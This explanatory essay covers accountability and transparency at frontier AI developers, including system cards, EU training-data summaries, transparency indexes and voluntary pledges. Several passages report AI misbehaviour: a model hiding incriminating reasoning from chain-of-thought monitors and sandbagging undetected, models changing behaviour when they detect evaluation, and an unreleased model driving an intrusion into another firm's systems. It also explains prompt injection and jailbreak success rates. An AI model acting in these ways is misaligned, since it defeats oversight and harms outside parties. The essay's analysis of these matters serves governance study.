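# Accountability, transparency and explainability in large AI companies: the mechanisms and the obstacles to adopting them

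## What accountability, transparency and explainability ask of an AI company

Governments, researchers and the public judge AI companies by their accountability, transparency and explainability. These standards apply to any firm that uses AI, but much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can read what a chatbot writes, but they mostly cannot see how the company trained the model, which tests the model failed, or what the company's own staff use it for.

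Accountability, transparency and explainability are different standards, and a company can meet one while ignoring the others. Treating the words as synonyms, as people often do, therefore causes trouble. Transparency means making information about a model or company available to the public or to a restricted group of outsiders, such as regulators. Explainability is the ability to give a true and usable account of why an AI system produced an output. Accountability means that the company must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

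Transparency does not guarantee explainability or accountability. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a case in which the discussion site Reddit released code indicating how its content moderation algorithm worked, but prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Even if they had agreed, Reddit would not have been accountable to them, because they had no power to make it change the code.

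Definitions of these terms vary. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST published and is now revising, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why. Researchers who work on large models more often use "explainability" for both the how and the why, and keep "interpretability" for research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The NIST guidance also states that "accountability presupposes transparency", though a company can be transparent without being accountable.

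### Accountability as a relation

Much of the writing on accountable algorithms borrows its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he wanted a way to tell whether critics were right in their repeated complaints that the European Union lacked accountability. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to give a count of what they possessed. Citizens now expect the authorities to do the accounting instead.

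In Bovens's model of accountability, an actor must tell a forum what it did and defend it. The forum can then ask questions and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor. Here the actor is an AI company, and the forum might be a regulator, a court, or even a journalist. A press release to the general public doesn't count as accountability in this model, because it has no particular forum and nobody gets to ask questions in response. A voluntary account doesn't count either, because the company must be obliged to give it.

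Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element. Some would call a relation accountable once there is reporting, justification and debate. Bovens sides with those who also require possible sanctions, because without them there is only "non-committal provision of information". That seems right for companies, which produce a great deal of such information. But he deliberately chose the softer word "consequences". An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still wins redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras is also a consequence. The forum doesn't have to do the punishing itself, either. Audit offices expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside tester with no legal powers can therefore help hold an AI company to account, provided that somebody with such powers reads the results.

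In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a praiseworthy quality of an organisation. The distinction is useful when reading corporate statements, because a company can welcome scrutiny and answer every letter without being obliged to account to anyone.

Deciding who belongs in the forum is harder. Lechterman points out that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and its critics can both be right. An AI company could likewise answer fully to its shareholders and to nobody else. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public, often acting through the courts, as a third party to Bovens's actor and forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that almost anyone harmed by blameworthy action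 may demand an explanation.

It can also be hard to tell who should answer for a model, because many people shape it, some of them at other firms that supplied data or software, and outsiders can seldom tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The usual response is to treat the company as a single actor and leave it to assign blame internally.

### From information to consequence

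For accountability to work in practice, someone must produce information about the model or the company's conduct, someone independent must verify it, and someone with power must act on it. Bovens treats verification as part of the forum's questioning. With AI companies it should be a separate step, because the company holds most of the evidence and few forums have the skill or access to check it.

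Suppose a company states that its model refuses dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. (The company is invented.) Here are some ways for this to go wrong:

- **Nothing published.** A salesman makes the claim in a meeting. The engineers have run tests, but the results stay in an internal folder, and nobody outside knows whether there were two tests or two thousand.
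- **A claim nobody can check.** The company publishes the sentence "our model refuses 99% of dangerous requests" and nothing more. Perhaps the testers tried hard to trick the model, or perhaps they asked once, politely. Perhaps they tested an older version than the one on sale.
- **A failure nobody can punish.** The company publishes its method and lets a university team repeat the test. The team finds that translating a request into another language gets an answer one time in five. The company thanks the team and carries on selling the model unchanged. No law forbids this, no contract mentions refusals, and no customer leaves.

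All of these failures can happen at an honest company, and in the first two versions the claim might be true. Strengthening one link does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a company that doubled the length of its published documents would do nothing about the third failure. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies the same reasoning to record-keeping, which supports accountability when the records help someone give an account to a forum.

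Explainability matters when the university team reports its result. If the model refuses because it represents the danger of the request, the failure in translation may be a narrow fault. If it refuses because it reacts to certain English words, a patch for one language will leave the others vulnerable. Test scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Someone also has to decide what "dangerous" means, and whether a toxicology student's homework question counts. Lechterman argues that accountability is a way to check compliance with a standard but cannot provide the standard itself, and the invented company has so far chosen its own standard.

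In practice, accountability arrangements fail at the same points. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reduces Bovens's account to three conditions (information, debate and judgment) and uses them to rate existing AI governance. One case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, though a statistician could easily understand them if they were disclosed. When the tool errs, neither the developer nor the jurisdiction has to justify itself in a structured forum. The judgment condition is partly met, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the tool but required written warnings and barred judges from treating its score as decisive. Rost rates accountability in this case as "strained".

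Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI as "strong". The agency had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025. Manufacturers submit evidence before sale, a public database collects reports of harm, advisory committees ask questions, and the agency can order changes or withdraw a device. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's. The comparison may also make the method look more effective than it is, since most of the devices are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, and none of them used generative AI. Recent frontier models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, which weakens verification even when the company hides nothing.

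### Promises, contracts and laws

The consequences at the end of the chain depend on the kind of duty the company is under. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires and no regulator enforces. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a long document on the model's tests, limits and safeguards) describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The company had adopted a new version of that policy two months earlier. A company can always rewrite its own voluntary rules, and if it breaks them, the consequences depend on how customers, staff and the press choose to respond. Their response may be severe, but it isn't guaranteed.

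A contractual duty binds the parties who signed, and normally only they can enforce it. The same system card mentions a usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the model, and procurement contracts that set welfare standards for the workers who help train and test it. Customers and suppliers owe these duties to Anthropic. A large customer could negotiate for Anthropic to owe it duties in return, but a third party harmed by the model usually has no contract to enforce.

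Legal duties bind every company in their scope, with or without its consent, and a public authority can enforce them. In the invented case, if the company had made only a voluntary promise, the university team's finding would bring it bad publicity. If the purchase contract specified refusal rates, the finding would let a hospital cancel its order, and if a statute specified them, the company might be fined. But law does not guarantee a complete chain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that California's main law on frontier AI requires confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and has no mechanism for independent verification.

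### Who needs the information

Alongside the problem of many hands, Bovens describes the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and judge it by different criteria. An AI company faces at least six audiences.

| Audience | What they have to decide | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to rely on an answer | Sources, limits, a sign of how certain the system is, what happens to their data |
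| Affected people, who may never have touched the system | Whether to contest a decision | Notice that AI played a part, the reasons, a route of appeal |
| Business customers | Which model to buy, and for what | Test results, limits on use, audits, contract terms |
| Investors | What could damage the company | Incidents, legal exposure, quality of internal controls |
| Researchers | Whether the company's claims hold | Methods, data, access to the model |
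| Regulators | Whether to intervene | Underlying evidence, incident reports, facts about internal use |

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 "builders" who develop it or put it into products, and 56 policymakers. All three groups wanted much the same thing from transparency, mainly accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users felt that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Among users, 29% had heard of or used system cards, compared with 73% of builders.

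What people want also depends on the task. When users picked the three most useful features, 12% included a statement of the system's limits for a low-stakes question, and 44% did for a health question. The share of builders who picked at least one governance feature, such as an independent audit or information on training data, rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose between models to buy.

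The survey has limitations. It recruited most users and builders through an online platform and many policymakers through the researchers' own networks, and it had no separate groups for investors or for people affected by AI they don't use. It also measured whether respondents believed a feature was available, and 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits were. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects information that exists but does not reach people, which leaves a user with a worrying symptom and a chatbot's answer in much the same position as if it did not exist.

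One document cannot serve all these readers, and some of the detail would help competitors or attackers. The common proposal is to give some readers more detail than others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the public summaries and sending sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes a similar division in an international pledge, where trusted actors such as a developer's home government receive further detail. The public then has to trust the people who see the rest, so it matters a lot that those people are independent.

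### Training, internal use and release

A general-purpose model is software that can perform many kinds of task, from summarising text to writing code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, algorithms adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they do not, and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Engineers do not write the refusal rule by hand, so they cannot open the program and read it, which is why explainability is so hard to achieve for these models.

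Next, developers build the model into a system. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. The company then deploys the system, internally or to customers, and keeps monitoring and updating it. These steps often overlap.

Internal use is the stage outsiders know least about. Kwon and Casper list the ways it differs from a public release. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request. The system may have access to the company's code and be able to launch training runs. There are no outside users to complain, and no journalists or rival firms trying the product. Companies also use these systems to build their next models, so Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of what the public eventually gets. Even if the invented company's claim about refusals is true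 of the product on sale, outsiders can't infer from it how the version its own researchers use behaves.

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for more than a month before outsiders had the system card describing its risks. The company considered the model a larger jump in capability than most. It was worried enough about an early version to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, and the system card came out in April, when the company released the model to a small number of partners.

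A check at release suits products whose main danger is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from an organisation that tests frontier models, gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples. It argues that AI models differ because possessing one, or using it in-house, can endanger outsiders. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or a model still in training could pursue goals that nobody intended. The last risk has since become less hypothetical. OpenAI reported that a research model it had never released was the main driver of an intrusion into another company's systems in July 2026.

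METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at a minimum before widespread internal use, while keeping tests before release, which can still catch misuse by customers. It is hard to know when to test an internal system because it may change continuously, with no launch date or version number to attach a check to. Charnock and colleagues address part of this problem by suggesting that developers report benchmark scores for internally used models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also define internal deployment by the work a model does, so a model that helps with AI research or generates training data counts even if the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper's narrower definition covers only systems available exclusively inside the company, so a developer could sell a model, keep using it to train its successor, and have no internal deployment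 to report.

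## Documentation: model cards, system cards and training-data summaries

Most of what outsiders know about a model comes from documents its developer writes. The practice began with much smaller systems. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets supplied with electronic components. A dataset's creators would answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses to avoid. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a similar document for trained models. It would describe in a page or two what the model is for and how well it performs, with separate results for different groups of people. A buyer could then see whether a face-analysis model made more mistakes with some faces than with others.

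Developers have adopted model cards widely but unevenly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had a card.

The leading companies now publish system cards, which cover the filters and monitoring around a model as well as the model itself. They are far longer than the original two-page model card design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and a reviewer who routinely reads the card for each new frontier model admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of this one. The original design had a section for training data, but according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release, Anthropic did not disclose the models' training data and methods,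 architecture, or parameter count (the number of weights).

### Inside a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September 2026, the day the company put the model on the EU market. It begins with a change log, which had six entries by the end of the month. OpenAI had corrected scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the original run, and had removed a chart to reduce confusion. It had also said more about the limits of its alignment tests, which look for a model acting against its developer's intentions: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In June, two days after publishing its own card, Anthropic similarly corrected figures that carried the wrong model's name. Correcting a card openly is good practice, but most people probably read it when the model comes out and so see the uncorrected version.

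The safety overview that follows has seven points. Four report improvements over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and another describes extra monitoring. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting the improvements, but the other two points are less favorable. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

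Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It put the findings near the top of the card even though they are unflattering.

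The next part of the card, on training data, is much less informative. Its one sentence states that OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but gives no dataset names, sources or sizes.

The section on internal deployment lists safeguards that OpenAI tightened after an incident involving Hugging Face. The company encrypts saved copies of the model, monitors every use of it with tools, and alerts staff who can stop a task. It paused work that did not comply. The section gives no figures, so a reader cannot tell how often monitoring led to an alert or how much work stopped.

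OpenAI publishes figures for its safety tests and explains how to read them. It built one set of tests from difficult real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. It also ran these tests without the filters that surround the finished product. However, OpenAI wrote the policies that define a safe answer, picked the conversations and ran the grading. It warns readers not to compare the scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data keep changing. Readers therefore can't trace a trend from one card to the next, except where OpenAI has rerun an older model for comparison.

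Some of the reported numbers make a model look safer than it is. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. OpenAI reports that the model's rate of resisting these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But this is an average over single queries, and attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, even at the higher rate. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, which the model passes only if it resists all of a given number of attempts.

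The choice of attacker also matters. OpenAI trained Astra against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, and then used GPT-Red for the internal injection tests. It took more care with its fixed set of jailbreaks, drawing half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It also worked with an outside firm, Gray Swan, on further injection tests.

### The EU's training-data summary

OpenAI has published more about Astra's training data elsewhere, because EU law obliges it to. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The main purpose is to help people enforce their rights. For example, a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books needs to know where it got its training text.

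Companies must summarise their training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the summary must appear by the day the model goes on the market, both on the company's website and wherever the company distributes the model. The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

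Blankvoort and colleagues describe the form as six pages long, with three sections. The first identifies the company and the model and gives the amount of training data in broad bands. The second lists the sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages the company's crawlers collected from the web, user data, synthetic data generated by other AI models, and anything else. In the third, the company explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

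OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has an entry for nearly every field, and some of the entries are useful. They give much more detail than the card's one sentence, disclosing that OpenAI may have trained Astra on people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings, that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that it collected some data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release.

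Other entries give little information. OpenAI puts the text at "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), but this is the form's highest range, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and it does not specify which edition. It ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rights-holders. The field for the most relevant domain names lists only categories, such as "region-specific portals".

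OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so GPTBot cannot have collected the earliest material, and OpenAI does not say in the summary who did. The novelist can learn from the summary how to keep GPTBot off her website in future, but she cannot learn whether OpenAI already has her books.

Blankvoort and colleagues devised a way to grade these summaries. An evaluator answers up to 242 questions about a document, giving 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient. The answers are weighted by importance and averaged into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and one for usefulness (whether someone could act on it). The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, earned an A and an A+. A document that Microsoft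 published with its Phi-4 model earned a D and an F. Microsoft answered the document's question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

A poor grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the evaluators treat optional fields as mandatory. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores instead of scoring independently, so the absence of recorded disagreements is weaker evidence that the grades are reliable. Companies with simple data can also get good grades more easily. Bria AI, which trains image models only on licensed pictures, got an A for usefulness partly because the form requires little detail about licensed data.

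The two Dublin researchers on the project now keep a public tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. In early December 2026 its grades included these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
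| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

### Late, partial and missing documents

Documentation is most useful on the day a model comes out, but companies do not always publish it by then. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro.

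Companies also use one document to cover several models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the one for GPT-6 Astra. This avoids repetition if the models are similar, but readers have to work out which of the earlier results still apply.

Training-data summaries came even later. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty to publish them began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. In December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticised both companies for publishing only brief descriptions in their model cards instead of meaningful summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. The four they found came from smaller organisations, and the Phi-4 document did not carry the official title. In March, *How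 Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year in which nobody could penalise them for not complying.

The dates fit that suspicion. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months later and three days before enforcement began. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had reported 39 summaries, and by early December the lab had found 80. Some of that growth reflects new models and more searching, but the prospect of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries they hadn't published during the year when the duty was not enforced.

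It did not produce good summaries, though. In August the typical grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic the year before for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary did not help settle whether it had. Mistral left out the name of its crawler, which website owners need to block it. The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI kept its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

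In December the lab listed another 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, needed a summary and did not seem to have one. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Summaries are so hard to find that the lab may have missed some.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what companies disclose. (A foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose model.) It is the third edition of a project by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, and it scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Upstream indicators cover what went into a model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. Model indicators cover its properties, tests and release. Downstream indicators cover what happens after release, including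 who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their main models, indicator by indicator. Seven did, and the researchers wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then judged every indicator independently. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion.

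The companies could then object. On average they clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. The marking is fairly lenient in places. For example, a company that rents its computers and does not know how much energy they used still gets the point if it admits this and names the supplier.

The other ten companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined to take part. One said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that it was too busy. A third thought this sort of transparency inappropriate for a firm that sells to businesses, although such firms got the best scores.

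IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which makes AI for companies, scored 72, and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic followed with 46, then Google with 41, Amazon with 39 and OpenAI with 35. (Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic's score as 43 in one place, but only 46 fits their average.) Midjourney and xAI shared last place with 14. The average was 40.69, truncated to 40 in the paper's abstract.

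| Domain | Indicators | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 9.2 (27%) | 0 and 34 |
| Model | 30 | 13.8 (46%) | 5 and 28 |
| Downstream | 36 | 17.8 (49%) | 7 and 33 |

Companies disclosed the least about how they made their models. Out of 34 points for this "upstream" information, Midjourney and Mistral scored 0, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3. Copyright lawsuits give companies one reason to withhold information about their data. But IBM scored all 34 points, so companies' failure to disclose is at least partly a choice.

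Downstream scores were better mainly because every company publishes rules for its users. The companies disclosed far less about the actual use of their models, and none gave detailed usage figures for its main model.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap was widest upstream, where the companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on the model's risks, so it has reason to ask what went into the model.

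That is plausible, but 13 companies are too few to establish it. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. The three leaders also all wrote their own reports, and companies that did so averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. IBM and Writer were the only companies to publish what their models cost, about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. They may have had less to hide than a company training a frontier model.

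Companies that release a model's weights for anyone to download are not always open about the rest. The five companies that did so averaged 50 points, against 35 for the others, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

### Whether transparency really fell

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the method each time, so these figures are weak evidence that companies became more open and then less so. Wan and colleagues do, however, write that progress "has deteriorated".

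For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the indicators but asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of that year's rise in scores therefore came from asking companies directly. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, only 9 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The researchers also made several indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

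The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index in 2025 and averaged only 21.5 points. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score dropped by 37 points. Some of the information the researchers could not find may have existed, since their AI agent found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company.

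Still, part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, which wrote its own report both times, lost 29 points. A new edition with the same indicators would help show how much of the decline is real, but the December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's website.

### What a high score is worth

A critic could object that none of this has much to do with safety. The scoring rewards companies for disclosing their practices, whether or not the practices are good, so a company that frankly described its own reckless conduct would score well. All points count the same, so disclosing an organisation chart is worth as much as disclosing a risk evaluation. Only ten of the indicators concern risks and the training that reduces them, and a company could disclose nothing on all ten and still score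 90.

A good score also doesn't guarantee other kinds of disclosure. IBM and Writer scored well, but IBM's Granite 4.1 and Writer's Palmyra X6 are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of models without an EU training-data summary. A company with a low score can still disclose something valuable. OpenAI scored 35, and less than a year later it publicly reported that its new model could evade its monitors.

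The usual reply is that a company with 14 points may have excellent safety practices, but without disclosure the public cannot know. This is a good reply, with two qualifications. First, disclosure does not always have to be public, because regulators can judge a company on confidential evidence. Second, someone must be able to check what is disclosed. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, but outsiders can repeat only IBM's tests.

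## Public pledges and safety frameworks, and how well they are kept

AI companies also make voluntary commitments about how they will behave. No regulator enforces these, so they depend on reputation. If outsiders see a company break a public promise, its customers, staff and investors think less of it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, applies this idea in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It grades AI companies twice a year and hopes that "reputational pressure" will offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. This can work only if promises are clear enough for people to tell when a company has broken them, and if people can find out what the company has done.

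Voluntary promises have some advantages over laws. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that companies can try different ways of keeping them and use one approach in several countries. But companies can refuse to sign, or sign and do nothing, or do something that nobody can verify. The public may then believe a company is dealing with a problem when nothing has changed.

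### Principles and practice

The first pledges were very general ethical principles for AI, which many companies published from 2016 onwards. Critics accused these companies of "ethics washing", or using the language of ethics to improve their image and keep regulators away. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) examines whether the charge was fair by studying 24 companies that built their own AI and had endorsed such principles. Nineteen had published their own, and the other five had only joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition whose members commit to shared principles. The study excludes Chinese companies and OpenAI, which had only recently become a commercial firm.

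The 19 sets of principles were very similar. All covered fairness and 18 covered transparency or explainability, but only 13 mentioned responsibility or accountability.

De Laat then searched the web for anything the 24 companies had reported doing about their principles. Fourteen had reported no concrete steps in governing AI. Seven of those, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on the subject. Eight companies had set up an ethics committee or something similar, but the five largest of these (Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Facebook) had no outside advisory group, although Google had previously created one.

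Google, Microsoft and IBM did far more than the rest. They trained their staff and released free software for detecting bias, explaining predictions and protecting privacy. De Laat concludes that the charge of ethics washing does not apply to them. That seems right about their effort, but free software is weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can publish a tool for detecting bias without checking its own products for bias. De Laat also notes that giving away the software can attract paying customers.

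There is still a gap between companies' principles and their practice. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 77 of 200 large technology companies had public AI principles, but only 24 explained how they governed AI internally. None showed that it had done a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a study of whom its AI systems could harm and how. Only nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before, although more than half of the 200 still had none.

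The zero partly reflects a demanding standard, since an assessment had to cover the systems a company buys and uses as well as those it develops. Microsoft came closest, with a study of technology it licenses to the police. The 200 companies also include chip makers, telephone operators and Uber, so the survey is limited evidence about frontier developers in particular. But it shows that reputational pressure can fail even when large investors apply it. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), investors who manage more than $11 trillion have joined its campaign on ethical AI, and they want evidence rather than just policy statements. Some of the companies without AI principles have persistently failed to respond to them.

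### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to do the following:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous faults, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
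- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July signers limited these promises to models more powerful than any then available. The White House created no way to check whether anyone kept the promises.

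Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question, agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The commitments' vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, the companies had promised "generally" to protect children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there.

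The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. IBM, which later topped the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scored 53%.

The companies did best where the promise suited them. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also a form of advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the US government, and eight companies scored nothing on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and nobody got full marks.)

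A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep details of their security from thieves. Still, for each question about weights, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The scores also depend on what a company makes. Some signers had few models of their own to protect, and companies whose products generate no audio or images got full marks on labelling such content.

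It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed anything. The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, against 45% for those who signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to what the July group was already doing. If so, a high score may mean only that a company promised to continue its existing practices. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it. These reports would be more useful if they also described what the companies were doing before the commitment.

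### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. A framework improves on a general principle because the company decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

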